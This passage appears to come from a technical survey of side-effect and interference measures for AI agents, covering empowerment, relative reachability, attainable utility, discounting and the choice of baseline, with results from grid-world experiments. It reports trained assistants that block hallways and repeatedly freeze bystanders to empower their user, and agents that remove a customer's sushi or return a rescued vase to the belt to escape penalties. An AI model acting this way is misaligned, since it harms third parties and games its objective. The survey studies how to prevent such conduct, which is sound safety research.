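The first of these is the hardest for an empowerment measure to detect. In an empty 5 × 5 grid, a bystander in the centre can reach 21 of the 25 cells within three steps. If the assistant sits on one of the cells three steps away, 20 remain, and three-step empowerment, measured as channel capacity, falls from 4.39 to 4.32 bits. If that cell is the bystander's goal, their attainable utility falls to zero. Yang and colleagues can count this as disempowerment because they count any loss, but a rule that ignored small losses would miss it.

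The bottleneck is easiest to follow in a hand-designed grid from the first version. The user starts in a corner, and the bystander has to leave through a hallway one cell wide. The assistant frees the user by pushing a box to the right, which blocks the hallway. The user would have gained as much if the assistant had stepped aside. The assistant could also have pulled the box back afterwards, but it never did, because the user would have gained nothing from that.

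In a similar grid where the assistant could push boxes but not pull them, it helped the user less than before and harmed the bystander about as much. This is evidence that making an assistant weaker doesn't automatically make it less harmful to bystanders. Removing the assistant's body in the third grid, so that it couldn't block anyone's way, didn't protect the bystander either. In the fourth grid, the assistant could freeze the bystander, for four steps in this version. Its objective referred only to the user, and it froze the bystander more often as training went on. The user's empowerment rose along with the number of freezes.

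Yang and colleagues then moved the key and the goals in the hallway grid to make 110 variants. The empowerment-maximizing assistant disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. In the other four, a goal in the hallway kept the assistant from pushing the box there. The pattern held whether the two people had the same goal or different ones, which suggests that the narrow hallway was the cause and that conflicting goals had little to do with it.

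### Adding the bystander to the objective

An obvious remedy is to reward the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Van der Heiden and others proposed this joint empowerment in 2020 to help cooperating agents coordinate. Yang and colleagues expected it to fail when they tested it on the 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander.

They report that this raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the layouts and made no significant difference in the other 48%. (An appendix to the first version counts 51 layouts with a rise and 55 without, or 48% and 52%, so the two figures may have been swapped.) In the layouts with a rise, the bystander had about 2.1% more empowerment than under a random assistant. In the rest, it had about 0.6% less, which could be due to chance. The 0.6% is an average across those layouts, so some of them could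 still have had a substantial loss.

Across the 106 layouts, this change made the user's reward significantly lower than with the original assistant and the bystander's significantly higher. The 2025 abstract announced extensions of empowerment that let an assistant help one person without harming another, but the later results are less encouraging, at least for this extension. In the one layout that Yang and colleagues show in detail, both people still did better than with a random assistant, so the user lost only part of the benefit of having help. How much of that benefit a user should have to give up depends on how the two people are weighted, and a plain sum weights them equally without justification.

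Joint empowerment also requires the assistant to know what every bystander can do. Yang and colleagues doubt that this is realistic when there are many bystanders. A home robot might learn what the residents can do, but it would know very little about a visitor.

### Comparing with a random assistant

An assistant that acts at random in a grid full of boxes sometimes frees people and sometimes shuts them in, so it isn't a neutral baseline. Whether a trained assistant counts as harmful therefore depends partly on how much harm the random one does.

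The effect is easy to calculate in the hub with five rooms. Suppose the reference assistant picks one of the four actions at random, and the affected agent then waits in the hub. The table gives the affected agent's average one-step empowerment, in bits, at each step of the wait.

| Assistant | First three steps | Each later step |
|---|---|---|
| Picks one of the four actions at random | 1.66 | 2.24 |
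| Does nothing | 2.32 | 2.32 |
| Locks room 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Freezes the affected agent | 0 | 2.32 |

For the first three steps, an assistant that locks room 1 leaves the affected agent with more empowerment than the random assistant, which might have frozen it. Without discounting, total empowerment is higher with the locking assistant for seven steps, so the locked door counts as disempowerment only from the eighth. Compared with an assistant that does nothing, locking the door reduces the affected agent's empowerment from the first step. Giving the random assistant a few more harmful actions would make every trained assistant look better without any change to the trained assistants or the hub.

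The estimate of empowerment also relies on random behaviour, because the program lets the assistant move at random too when it simulates the bystander's next three steps. If the assistant has learned to stand in a doorway all day, the simulation may still move it away at the next step, so the estimate understates the blockage. A box in the same doorway stays there unless someone happens to move it. The measure is therefore better at detecting changes to the surroundings than at detecting a policy of being in the way. Shah and colleagues found in their linked pendulums that an agent's empowerment depends on the policies of the agents around it as well as on their strength, which is a good reason to simulate the assistant's real policy.

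### Small grids and bystanders who never learn

In a 25-cell grid, one box or one robot can close off a large part of the world, while the same box in a warehouse would usually matter much less. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the hallway grids needed a bottleneck, a passage that only one agent can use at a time. The randomly generated layouts are a fairer test, but they too start with a user hemmed in by boxes. The percentages therefore don't estimate how often an assistant in an ordinary building would disempower someone.

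The people in the grids are also very simple. In the revised version they follow fixed policies based on A*, a standard method for finding the shortest path. They can find a way around a box, but they can't learn that the assistant tends to block the hallway and so decide to leave earlier the next day, and they can't ask it to move. Real bystanders would avoid some of the losses by doing these things. They might also avoid rooms where the robot works, which is a separate loss that a fixed policy can't show. Heitzig and Potham's model of human behaviour allows for both effects in principle, because it includes how people adapt to what the robot has done so far.

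There is little evidence yet on bystanders outside simulations. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review, describes how an assistant built for one user can come to involve other people, for example through shared devices, connected accounts and tasks it carries out for the user. Some of these people never interact with the assistant. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large study of real conversations with AI assistants, looked for signs that the assistants disempower their own users and found that severe cases made up a small share of conversations. It leaves the disempowerment of other people through an assistant's actions to future work. Conversations alone may be a poor source for studying this, because a bystander who has lost an option may not appear in them.

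## Temporary and irreversible losses of options

In Yang and colleagues' grids, some losses of options end by themselves. A frozen bystander, for example, can move again after three steps. Other losses last until someone moves a box. People usually call a loss disabling only when it is large and the victim can't soon undo it. A definition of disabling therefore has to specify what counts as undoing a loss, who must be able to do it and how quickly.

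### Three kinds of restoration

Suppose the acting agent has put room 1 out of the affected agent's reach. We can ask whether anyone can bring back the original state, whether anyone can give the affected agent its abilities back, and whether the affected agent can recover them by itself. The answers can differ:

| What the acting agent does | Someone can restore the state | Someone can restore the abilities | The affected agent can do so itself |
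|---|---|---|---|
| Locks room 1 and keeps the only key | Yes | Yes | No |
| Locks room 1 and melts the key, but the affected agent can cut a new one | No | Yes | Yes |
| Locks room 1 for good | No | No | No |
| Freezes the affected agent for three steps | Yes | Yes | Yes, by waiting |

The lock with a single key shows why reversibility alone is a poor test of disabling. The acting agent can undo the locking by turning the key, but until it chooses to, the affected agent can do nothing about room 1. Confining someone to a prison cell is reversible in the same way. With the melted key, the original state cannot be restored, yet the affected agent loses only the time it takes to cut a new key.

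The last column is closest to what people mean by disabling, although it can be too strict when help is reliable. Someone stuck in a lift can't repair it, but few people would call them disabled if a technician is five minutes away.

Nobody can restore an original state exactly, because time has passed, so someone has to decide which differences to ignore. Krakovna and colleagues suggest a version for large worlds that gives partial credit for reaching a similar state. The credit is e^(−δ), where δ is the distance between the state reached and the target, so an exact match gets 1 and a distant state gets almost 0.

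Restoring an agent's abilities can also take more than restoring its access. *I Would If I Could* (2026) presents a logic for reasoning about what groups of agents can achieve when someone grants them the right to perform an action. In one example, two robots have to reach Bob's room. Granting one of them the right to move right isn't enough to get them there in one step, because the other still doesn't know which way to go. Similarly, an acting agent that unlocks room 1 restores little if the affected agent still believes the door is locked.

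### From reversibility to relative reachability

Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of a state y from a state x as

R(x; y) = max over policies of E[γᴺ]

where N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y. If it never gets there, γᴺ counts as 0. With γ = 1, reachability is the highest probability with which the agent can ever reach y, however long it takes.

A plain test of reversibility measures only how reachable the baseline state is. The corresponding penalty, *unreachability*, is 1 − R(current state; baseline state). Without discounting, this penalty reaches its maximum of 1 as soon as the agent does anything it can't undo, so an agent that has broken one vase gets no further penalty for breaking another ninety-nine. A strict rule against ever making the starting state unreachable wouldn't help, because it would forbid breaking eggs to make an omelette, whatever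 the reward.

*Relative reachability* looks at every state instead:

d = (1/|S|) · Σ max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

The sum runs over all states s, and |S| is their number. The measure is the average loss of reachability, and gains don't offset losses. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a world with two vases, which has four states. Breaking one vase puts two of the four states out of reach, for a penalty of 1/2. Breaking both puts three out of reach, for a penalty of 3/4, while undiscounted unreachability is 1 in both cases.

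The improvement is smaller than it looks when many separate things can be broken. With a hundred vases, breaking k of them leaves a fraction 1/2ᵏ of the combinations reachable, so the penalty is 1 − 1/2ᵏ. Breaking the first vase adds 0.5 to the penalty, and breaking the eleventh adds less than 0.0005. If the penalty used one target per vase instead of one per combination, each broken vase would add the same amount. Krakovna and colleagues propose using a set of representative states, but their reason is that computing reachability between all pairs of states is practical only in very small worlds.

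Experiments in small grids compared unreachability, relative reachability and attainable utility. The clearest difference appeared in a grid where a box blocks the way to the goal. On the shortest route, the agent pushes the box into a corner, where it can no longer be moved. On a slightly longer route, the agent pushes the box to one side, and the box remains movable. Both pushes are irreversible in the strict sense, because the agent ends up on the other side of the box and can't recreate the starting position exactly.

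On a scale where 0 means the box ends up in the corner and 1 means the best possible behaviour, the unreachability penalty scored 0 with every baseline, the same as no penalty. The relative reachability and attainable utility penalties scored close to 1 with every baseline.

In another grid, a dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a person who will eat it. With the starting state as the baseline, the other two measures led the agent to take the dish away. Unreachability avoided this only because the starting state was out of reach whatever the agent did, so its penalty stayed at 1 and could not influence the agent's behaviour.

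Whether a measure uses states or reward functions seems to matter less. Turner and colleagues tested agents in five grid worlds, and relative reachability failed two tests that the full AUP agent passed. They attribute the failures to its baseline and to its counting only decreases in reachability, and they expected it to pass all five if it used their choices for both.

### Restating the measure for the affected agent

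For interference, the maximum in the definition of reachability should run over the affected agent's policies, while the acting agent follows a stated policy of its own:

R_B(x; y) = max over the affected agent's policies of E[γᴺ]

interference = Σ w(s) · max(R_B(baseline; s) − R_B(current; s), 0)

The weights w(s) can all be 1/|S|, or they can be larger for states that people care about, as Krakovna and colleagues suggest for the original measure. In the hub, with one target per room, the losses-only reward of Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues penalizes the same loss, apart from a common factor of γ that arises because R discounts the first step too.

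In the case of the single key, the affected agent's loss depends on the policy assumed for the acting agent. If the acting agent never opens the door, the affected agent cannot reach room 1. If it opens the door whenever the affected agent knocks, reaching room 1 takes one or two more steps. A calculation that allowed the two agents to cooperate would show no loss in either case, because together they can still open the door.

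Yang and colleagues object that measures of reachability can miss a loss of influence, since a state may remain accessible only because of what others do. In an extreme case, a guide drags a visitor through every room of a museum on a fixed tour. The visitor reaches every room with probability 1, so undiscounted reachability is perfect, even though nothing the visitor does matters. Restricting the maximum to the visitor's own policies still misses the loss, because every policy leads to the same tour, but empowerment detects it.

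Reachability also accounts only for the time needed to reach a state. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a state one step away counts as easy to reach even if getting there brings a large negative reward. If an acting agent electrified a door handle without locking the door, the affected agent's reachability would not change. Its attainable utility would fall if its reward function penalized the shock.

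Published experiments with the affected agent's version of relative reachability are hard to find, if any exist. The closest measure is the discrete choice of Franzmeyer and colleagues, but it has no baseline and doesn't record which states it counts, so it can't detect when the agent loses access to one room and gains access to another.

### How the discount factor decides the verdict

A three-step freeze in the hub delays every goal by three steps but puts no room permanently out of reach. Each of the four open rooms is then worth γ³ instead of 1, so average attainable utility is 0.8 × γ³. Permanently locking room 1 leaves the average at 0.6 for any discount factor.

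| | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Lock room 1 for good | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Freeze for three steps | 0.583 | 0.776 | 0.8 |
| Shortest freeze that is worse than the lock | 3 steps | 29 steps | None |

As with Heitzig and Potham's measure of power, the freeze is worse than the lock at a discount factor of 0.9 but better at 0.99. Without discounting, no finite freeze counts as a loss. Empowerment depends on its horizon in a similar way, but changes abruptly between three and four steps.

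The discount factor should therefore reflect how much delay harms the affected agent, and we can't interpret it without knowing how long a step lasts. If a step is one second, a discount factor of 0.9 halves the value of a goal about every seven seconds, which would be far too fast for most people waiting at a door. At 0.99, the value halves in just over a minute. Turner and colleagues found that at low discount factors, the auxiliary values in AUP depended heavily on the agent's immediate surroundings, so the penalty discouraged the agent from moving at all. A discount factor of about 0.996 worked best in the world where the agent could wedge a crate into a corner. A measure of interference with a low discount factor would similarly exaggerate the harm done by a robot that briefly steps into someone's path.

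A smooth discount also fails to account for deadlines. Suppose room 4 locks itself after two steps, whatever anyone does. Without the freeze, the affected agent can still enter any open room at once. With it, the agent can enter only rooms 1 to 3 once the freeze ends, and at γ = 0.99 its average attainable utility is 0.6 × 0.970 = 0.582. The freeze is now worse than locking room 1. A test that checked only whether the freeze wears off would miss that the agent has permanently lost one of its goals, even though it can again make every movement it could make before.

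### Short blocks that never let an agent act

If the acting agent repeats the freeze every time it wears off, as some assistants learned to do in Yang and colleagues' experiments, the affected agent never enters a room, even though each freeze is reversible.

Whether a measure detects this depends on how it models later steps. If it compares each freeze with doing nothing, on the assumption that no more freezes follow, the loss from one freeze is 0.8 × (1 − γ³), or 0.024 at γ = 0.99. This is 3% of what the affected agent had, so a rule that allowed any action that causes a loss of less than 5% would permit every freeze in the series.

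Adding up the penalties works better, provided there is some discounting. If the acting agent pays for a freeze every three steps, the discounted total is

0.8 · (1 − γ³) · (1 + γ³ + γ⁶ + …) = 0.8

which is exactly the affected agent's whole attainable utility. This holds for every discount factor below 1. At γ = 1 each freeze costs nothing, so the total is 0, and a policy that immobilizes someone forever counts as no interference. Undiscounted relative reachability has this fault if it assumes that the acting agent will stop after each freeze.

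The more direct remedy is to evaluate the acting agent's policy as a whole. If the calculation includes the freezes that the acting agent will carry out, the affected agent's attainable utility is 0 at the start, and a single comparison shows the full loss of 0.8. This requires reliably predicting the acting agent's behaviour, which its designer is usually best placed to do.

A limit on the total time blocked is simpler but can fail, because the length of the free periods between freezes also matters. In the hub, one free step between freezes is enough to enter a room. But if opening a door took two steps in a row, one to turn the handle and one to push, a repeating cycle of three frozen steps and one free step would keep the affected agent out forever. A cycle of six frozen steps and two free ones would let it in, although the agent is free a quarter of the time in both cases.

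### Learning whether a loss is reversible

In a small grid, a program can list every state and work out which ones an agent can get back to. Where listing every state is impractical, an agent has to estimate this from experience. *There Is No Turning Back* (2021) proposed learning reversibility from the order of events, by training a classifier to predict which of two events from the same recorded run came first. If a vase is always whole before it is broken, breaking it is probably irreversible. If two events are equally likely to occur in either order, the change between them is probably reversible. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) also trained a classifier, to estimate whether the agent's current state is irreversible.

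Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025), in *Learning to Undo*, criticize the classifier based on event order because it depends on what the agent happened to do while collecting data. An agent that never goes back through a door may learn that doors are irreversible. They instead record, for each state and action, how often the agent returns to that state within K steps. With K = 2, a three-step freeze would count as irreversible, and with K = 10 it could count as fully reversible. The agent may also return much less often than it could, so their estimate still depends on its behaviour.

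They combined the estimate with a rollback that returns the agent to its previous state when a move looks bad. In a grid where the agent walks beside a cliff, the combination reduced falls by more than 99.8%. When they removed one component at a time, they found that the improvement came mainly from the rollback. A robot that has locked someone out of a real room can't undo its action this way, as a program can in a simulated grid.

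The method based on event order also can't distinguish harmless rest from permanent entrapment, which matters for blocked agents. Shaik and Venkataraman (2026) point out in *REVERSAL-BENCH* that when an object has fallen out of reach and lies still, each moment looks the same as the next, so the sequence looks the same in reverse. Similarly, two successive observations of an affected agent's position in the hub would be identical whether it was resting, frozen for three steps or locked in for good.

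Their alternative is to test whether recovery is possible. They save the complete state of a simulator, try recovery routines suited to the task, and then restore the saved state. If no attempt returns to the range of states where the task normally begins, they label the saved state irreversible. They call these labels conservative, but the labels can overstate irreversibility because the search may miss a difficult way to recover.

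In one of their tasks, two robot arms may drop an item into a gap where neither can reach it. An item that only one arm could still reach would presumably count as recoverable, even if the other arm needed it. To test for disabling, the search would have to use only the affected agent's actions while the acting agent follows its real policy.

Shaik and Venkataraman also trained an estimator of the agent's chance of getting back, and overrode the agent's actions when the estimate fell too low. In a navigation task with a small trap, the override reduced the share of runs that ended in the trap from 63% to 0%. With a much larger trap, it made almost no difference (89% against 88%). An override that used the simulator's own labels kept the agent out of every trap, but with the two largest traps the agent never reached the goal.

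In a second task, a robot arm pushes a cube near the edge of a table. The estimator predicted falls very accurately, but in the hardest setting with reported results, the cube still fell in about 95% of runs, with or without an override. The cube was already sliding towards the edge, and the arm couldn't reach around to stop it.

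## Choosing the no-interference baseline when one agent acts

Suppose the affected agent can enter three rooms today. It has lost something if it could otherwise have entered four, and gained something if it could otherwise have entered two. Reachability, attainable utility and empowerment all leave open what "otherwise" means. Even with a single acting agent, researchers have used at least six baselines:

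- *Initial state*: the world as it was when the acting agent began.
- *Inaction from the start*: the world as it would be now if the acting agent had done nothing since it began.
- *Stepwise inaction*: the world as it would be if the acting agent had done nothing in place of its last action.
- *Default policy*: the world as it would be if the acting agent had followed some ordinary course of behaviour, such as keeping to its lane.
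- *Random policy*: the world as it would be if the acting agent had picked its actions at random, like the reference assistant of Yang and colleagues.
- *Never switched on*: the world as it would be without a working acting agent.

According to Turner and colleagues, three of these baselines correspond to different assumptions about how the world came to suit people. The initial state makes sense if people have already arranged things as they want them, inaction from the start if existing processes will turn out well when left alone, and stepwise inaction if people keep readjusting things in response to what the agent does. Turner and colleagues chose stepwise inaction for AUP, and it remains in use. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts it for much the same reasons, and *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026)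 still defines the AUP penalty by comparing each action with a single baseline action.

### Five cases

Most of the known faults show up in five small cases, each with a robot as the acting agent:

- *Sushi*: a dish moves along a conveyor belt towards a customer who will eat it. The robot's own task has nothing to do with the dish.
- *Vase*: a vase moves along a belt and will smash at the end. The robot's task is to take it off.
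- *Door*: the robot has to open the front door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over the owner's vase.
- *Road*: the robot is driving a passenger along a winding road, where doing nothing for one step means a crash. It may spill the passenger's coffee.
- *Corner*: a bystander is stuck behind a box that the robot could move.

In the table, the robot receives a penalty for any change, up or down, in what the person concerned can do. The default policy, which the robot would have followed from the start, is to leave belts and doors alone and follow the road.

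| Baseline | Does the robot gain by taking the sushi away? | By putting the vase back on the belt? | By closing the door? | Does it pay for spilling the coffee? | For leaving the bystander stuck? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial state | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Inaction from the start | No | Yes | Yes | Only if the car was parked at the start | No |
| Stepwise inaction | No | No | No | No | No |
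| Default policy | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if the default is to move the box |
| Random policy | A little | A little | A little | Hardly | A little |
| Never switched on | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the car would have crashed | No |

Most people would want the first four answers to be no, no, yes and yes, but no row has all four. People disagree about the last question.

### How the initial state rewards interference

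At the start, the customer can eat the sushi. Once they have eaten it, they can't eat it again, so the robot is penalized for a loss relative to the initial state, even though the customer caused that loss and enjoyed the sushi. The robot can avoid the penalty by taking the dish off the belt. This interference incentive is why Krakovna and colleagues' agents took the dish away when the initial state was the baseline.

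The fault is worse when the measure concerns the affected agent's own options, because people use up options whenever they choose. Entering any room from the hub ends the affected agent's task, so its average attainable utility falls from 0.8 to 0. An acting agent with this baseline would do best by persuading the affected agent to stay in the hub.

The initial state can also be too lenient a baseline. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, call an AI's performance detrimental if it falls below the value people would get if nobody deployed the AI. In their grid world, human activity gradually improves the world according to the designer's preferences. Keeping the world as it is when the AI becomes available is worth about 4.1, while letting people carry on as before is worth about 7.8. An AI that froze everything would pass a comparison with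 the initial state but deprive people of nearly half the value they would have had without it.

### Offsetting

Using inaction from the start as the baseline removes the incentive to take the sushi, because the customer eats it in the baseline too. But it creates a different problem in the vase case. Krakovna and colleagues gave an agent a reward of 50 for taking the vase off the belt in a 20-step episode. In the baseline, the vase breaks. After the agent rescues it, the actual world differs from the baseline at every later step, and the agent is penalized each time. The agent can keep the reward and avoid further penalties by putting the vase back on the belt.

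Agents penalized for absolute differences rescued the vase, then put it back on the belt. So did agents penalized only for losses of discounted reachability, presumably because a state with a broken vase takes longer to reach while the vase is safe. Without discounting, agents penalized only for losses left the vase off the belt, since removing it is reversible and incurs no penalty. Stepwise inaction prevented offsetting with every measure, because the agent is penalized for the rescue only once, when it collects the reward.

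The offsetting objection is weaker when the measure concerns other people's abilities. The vase's owner gains from the rescue, so a rule that counts only the owner's losses gives the robot no reason to break the vase afterwards, unless some goal on the list requires a broken vase. Some offsetting is also desirable, such as when an agent returns a factory key it borrowed.

### Delayed effects

Stepwise inaction has trouble with effects that take time. If the robot puts a vase on a belt, the vase is still whole one step later. When it breaks, it would have broken whatever the robot did at that step, so the robot never pays. The usual remedy is an *inaction rollout*, which simulates further steps of doing nothing, both from the current state and from the baseline state. Turner and colleagues compare the two simulations at one later step, which misses anything that happens after it. Krakovna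 and colleagues average over all later steps, replacing the value V of a state with

RV(s) = (1 − γ) · Σ γᵏ · V(sₖ)

where sₖ is the state after k more steps of inaction. The vase then counts as lost as soon as the robot puts it on the belt.

This doesn't help in the door case from *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*. When the robot opens the door, the rollout predicts that the vase will break, so the robot is penalized. It can't avoid this penalty if it is to reach the shop. One step later, the door is open and the vase will break by default. Leaving for the shop now adds no penalty, while closing the door takes an extra step and doesn't cancel the earlier penalty. If the robot is penalized for gains as well as losses, closing the door adds a new penalty, because it saves a vase that would otherwise have broken.

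A car that accelerates towards a pedestrian crossing has the same incentive. It receives the penalty for hitting a pedestrian as soon as it accelerates, and from then on, running the red light is the default.

The same thing happens in the hub if the acting agent has to lock room 1 while it works there. With a stepwise baseline, the agent is penalized for blocking access when it locks the room, but has no reason to unlock it when it leaves. This is a serious fault in a measure of interference, because many ordinary jobs involve blocking someone temporarily and then restoring their access.

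*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* therefore recommends the baseline of inaction from the start, and relies on the task reward to prevent the bad kind of offsetting. If the robot receives a reward in every state where the vase is whole, not just once for lifting it, the robot no longer benefits from putting it back on the belt. Krakovna has also suggested a compromise for tasks with occasional rewards, in which the do-nothing simulation restarts from the current state each time the agent receives a reward. The robot could then keep the vase safe without penalty and would still have a reason to close the door on the way to the shop.

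Inaction from the start also has a technical drawback. The agent has to know how many steps have passed to compute the penalty, so the current state alone is not enough. One way to avoid this is to compare the agent's whole plan with a plan of doing nothing, just once, at the beginning. This requires a complete model of the world, but it would also detect a series of short freezes that together immobilize someone.

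### When doing nothing is not harmless

Krakovna and colleagues raise the road case against their own choice of stepwise inaction. At almost any point on a winding road, a car will crash if its driver does nothing. The driver therefore gets no penalty for spilling coffee, because the coffee would have spilled in the crash. The result is much worse when the penalty is based on the passenger's options, because the passenger may be dead in the baseline. The driver could then lock the doors and take them to another city, and this would not count as a loss of options.

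The baseline of inaction from the start works if the car was parked when the robot began. If the robot took over a moving car on a bend, the car also crashes under this baseline. Outside a simulation with fixed episodes, it is often unclear when an agent "began".

Krakovna and colleagues suggest following the road as a better default, but they note that this is hard to define without reference to the task. A robot's designer could train a simple, unambitious policy for ordinary situations and use it as the default. But whoever chooses "follow the road" has already made a judgement about what a competent driver ought to do.

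An agent can also block others by doing nothing. Suppose someone delivers a robot and leaves it in the only doorway. If the robot stays there, its behavior matches both inaction baselines. Switching it off wouldn't clear the doorway either. The blockage counts as a loss only if the robot is absent in the baseline. Marklund and colleagues represent this absence with a separate set of transition probabilities for a world where nobody deploys the agent, so the baseline doesn't have to be one of the agent's own actions.

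### Answering for other people's reactions

The choice of baseline determines whether a robot is penalized for how people respond to its actions. Suppose a robot pushes a vase within reach of someone who then decides to break it. The vase would be whole if the robot had never acted, so a penalty measured against inaction includes the effect of that person's decision. A robot penalized for everything people do in response to it has a reason to keep them from doing much. In early work on this problem, Turner called an agent *clingy* if it stops other people from having effects as well as avoiding effects of its own.

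Turner worked out a step-by-step comparison that does not penalize the robot for what people choose to do, but he saw that the robot could then avoid a penalty by threatening someone into doing the damage for it. He suspected that no simple formula could distinguish a threat from ordinary influence without a judgement about which kinds of influence are acceptable.

Krakovna replied that penalizing the robot for people's reactions need not lead it to immobilize them, since immobilizing people is itself a very large effect. The robot might just be careful about how it influences them. This reply is stronger when the penalty measures people's options directly. If an acting agent in the hub bribes a caretaker to lock room 1, it seems right to penalize the acting agent for the affected agent's loss. The acting agent could avoid a penalty by tying up the caretaker only if the measure omitted the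 caretaker's own options.

### Filtering out tasks that would have become impossible anyway

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* formally defines the interference incentive and proves that one method avoids it. The method rewards an agent for remaining able to do another task after the current one. Each possible future task i is to reach some goal state. The task has probability F(i) and is worth γᴺ, where N is the number of steps the agent would need.

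To test for an interference incentive, one removes the reward for the current task and leaves only this auxiliary reward. The incentive exists if some policy then earns more from the initial state than the baseline policy does. For example, suppose the world moves from state x₀ to state x₁ by default and can't go back, but the agent can hold it at x₀. Holding it keeps both states within reach, and it pays whenever

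F(0) > (1 − γ) · F(1)

With γ = 0.99, the agent will stop the change unless a task at x₁ is at least a hundred times as likely as a task at x₀. An agent that values its future options will therefore try to stop almost any irreversible change, whoever causes it.

The remedy is to add a second, imaginary agent that follows the baseline policy during the current task. Both agents then try to reach the same goal state, and the real agent receives its reward only when both have arrived. If they need N and N′ steps, the task is worth γ^max(N, N′). In a deterministic world, this is the smaller of the two agents' values, so the real agent gains nothing from keeping a task possible if the baseline policy would have made it impossible.

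Since max(N, N′) is never less than N′, no policy can receive more than γ^N′ for a task, and the baseline policy receives exactly that. The baseline policy is therefore always optimal for the auxiliary reward alone. This creates the same incentives as relative reachability that penalizes only losses and uses inaction from the start as its baseline.

The guarantee fails when the environment is random. Suppose a person has a 10% chance of knocking over a vase that a future task needs. If the agent does nothing, and chance events in the real and imaginary worlds are independent, the vase survives in both with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If the agent guards the vase, the probability rises to 0.9, so the agent gains by interfering with the person. The paper suggests giving both worlds the same random outcomes, so that the person knocks over the vase in both or in neither. A simulator can do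 this by reusing its random seed, but the paper leaves open how to do it elsewhere.

Richens and colleagues do something similar in their definition of harm. They use a structural causal model, which represents chance as hidden variables and keeps these fixed when the action changes. This requires knowing how the world produces outcomes, not just the statistics on each action's outcomes.

The experiments used small grid worlds. In *Sushi*, the dish is on a belt. In *Vase*, a vase stands on the shortest path, and in *Box*, the agent can permanently push a box into a corner. In the two coin worlds, an agent collecting coins can save time by pushing boxes into places where they get stuck. The table gives the average number of interferences per episode for *Sushi* and the average number of side effects for the others. "Exact" agents computed the auxiliary reward directly, while "learned" agents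 estimated it with a neural network.

| Auxiliary reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Return to the initial state | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, with baseline, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, no baseline, learned | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
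| Future tasks, with baseline, learned | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The exact method ran out of memory in the world with three coins. Adding the baseline nearly eliminated interference without changing the number of side effects, which supports the claim that interference comes from the baseline. However, only one of the five worlds contained anything that changed by itself, and "doing nothing" was an obvious baseline policy in all five. The paper leaves the choice of a baseline policy in less obvious settings to later work.

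The method measures the acting agent's own abilities, but the same kind of filter extends easily to the other agent's options. The losses-only reward of Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues would have this filter if it replaced the initial state with the state that inaction would have produced by then. The acting agent would then no longer be penalized for rust on the other agent's hammer if the hammer was going to rust anyway.

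### Withheld golf clubs and boxes left in place

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* treats the baseline as what happens by default, which may be neither safe nor good. On this view, if doing nothing leads to a bad outcome, the agent didn't cause it and shouldn't be penalized for it. This is a position on a moral question, because it means that an omission never counts as interference.

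Richens and colleagues let whoever applies their measure choose the default. One might compare a medicine with a placebo, and a doctor's actions with standard clinical practice when judging negligence. They illustrate the choice with Alice, who doesn't give Bob a set of golf clubs he would have liked. If the default is that she gives him nothing, she hasn't harmed him. But if Alice works in a golf shop and Bob has already paid, the default is that she hands over the clubs, so keeping them harms him, even though she does the same thing in both cases and Bob ends up without clubs either way.

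Their treatment example shows how much the expected harm can change with the default. A doctor withholds a treatment with which 60% of patients recover, half of whom would have recovered without it. Compared with no treatment, the expected harm is 0. Compared with giving the treatment, it is 0.3, because three patients in ten recover only if they receive it. Giving the treatment is a suitable default for a doctor whose guidelines require it, while no treatment is suitable for a passing stranger. Beckers and colleagues use a level of utility as the default instead of an action, but harm still depends on which default is chosen. For example, a waiter who gets no tip is harmed if the default is receiving one.

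The bystander in the corner is a similar case. If the robot belongs to a stranger and just happens to be nearby, leaving the box alone is a natural default, and a robot that does so has only failed to help. If the building employs the robot to keep its passages clear, the default is to move the box, and leaving it there takes away everything the bystander could have done outside the corner. A robot that put the box there itself should also have to move it. The inaction-from-the-start baseline gives it a reason to do so, but the stepwise inaction baseline penalizes it once for placing the box and not for leaving it there afterwards.

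Yang and colleagues compare the trained assistant with one that acts at random, which sets a less plausible standard. If the random assistant would have moved the box in 30% of runs, the trained assistant owes the bystander 30% of the value of being free. Few people would accept that a duty to rescue depends on how often random behaviour would have led to a rescue. "Disempowerment by omission" is a reasonable description if the assistant had some duty towards the bystander, but a comparison with random behaviour can't establish that duty.

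### Comparing with a world where the AI stayed off

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, make the "never switched on" baseline precise by imagining that a signal must travel along a wire to start the AI. They compare the world where the signal arrives with the world where something blocks it. The AI is almost certain to start, but the small chance of a blocked signal gives the comparison a definite meaning. Turner's non-obstruction also compares "on" with "off".

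One objection is that people whose AI fails to start will usually try again. A blocked signal, for instance, would lead them to check the wire. The "off" world then soon contains a nearly identical AI, so the comparison shows almost no interference, however badly both AIs treat people. Assuming that the second AI also fails doesn't help, because people would then try a third. A critic of Turner's definition followed this regress through several hundred failures, after which only people who like rebooting machines would still be trying.

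Turner answered that the comparison calls for some common sense, and that one should imagine what people could achieve by their own efforts over a limited time, such as a month, without switching on a substitute. This stops the regress, but the baseline becomes a stipulation rather than a prediction of what people would really do, and somebody has to decide which of their likely responses to leave out.

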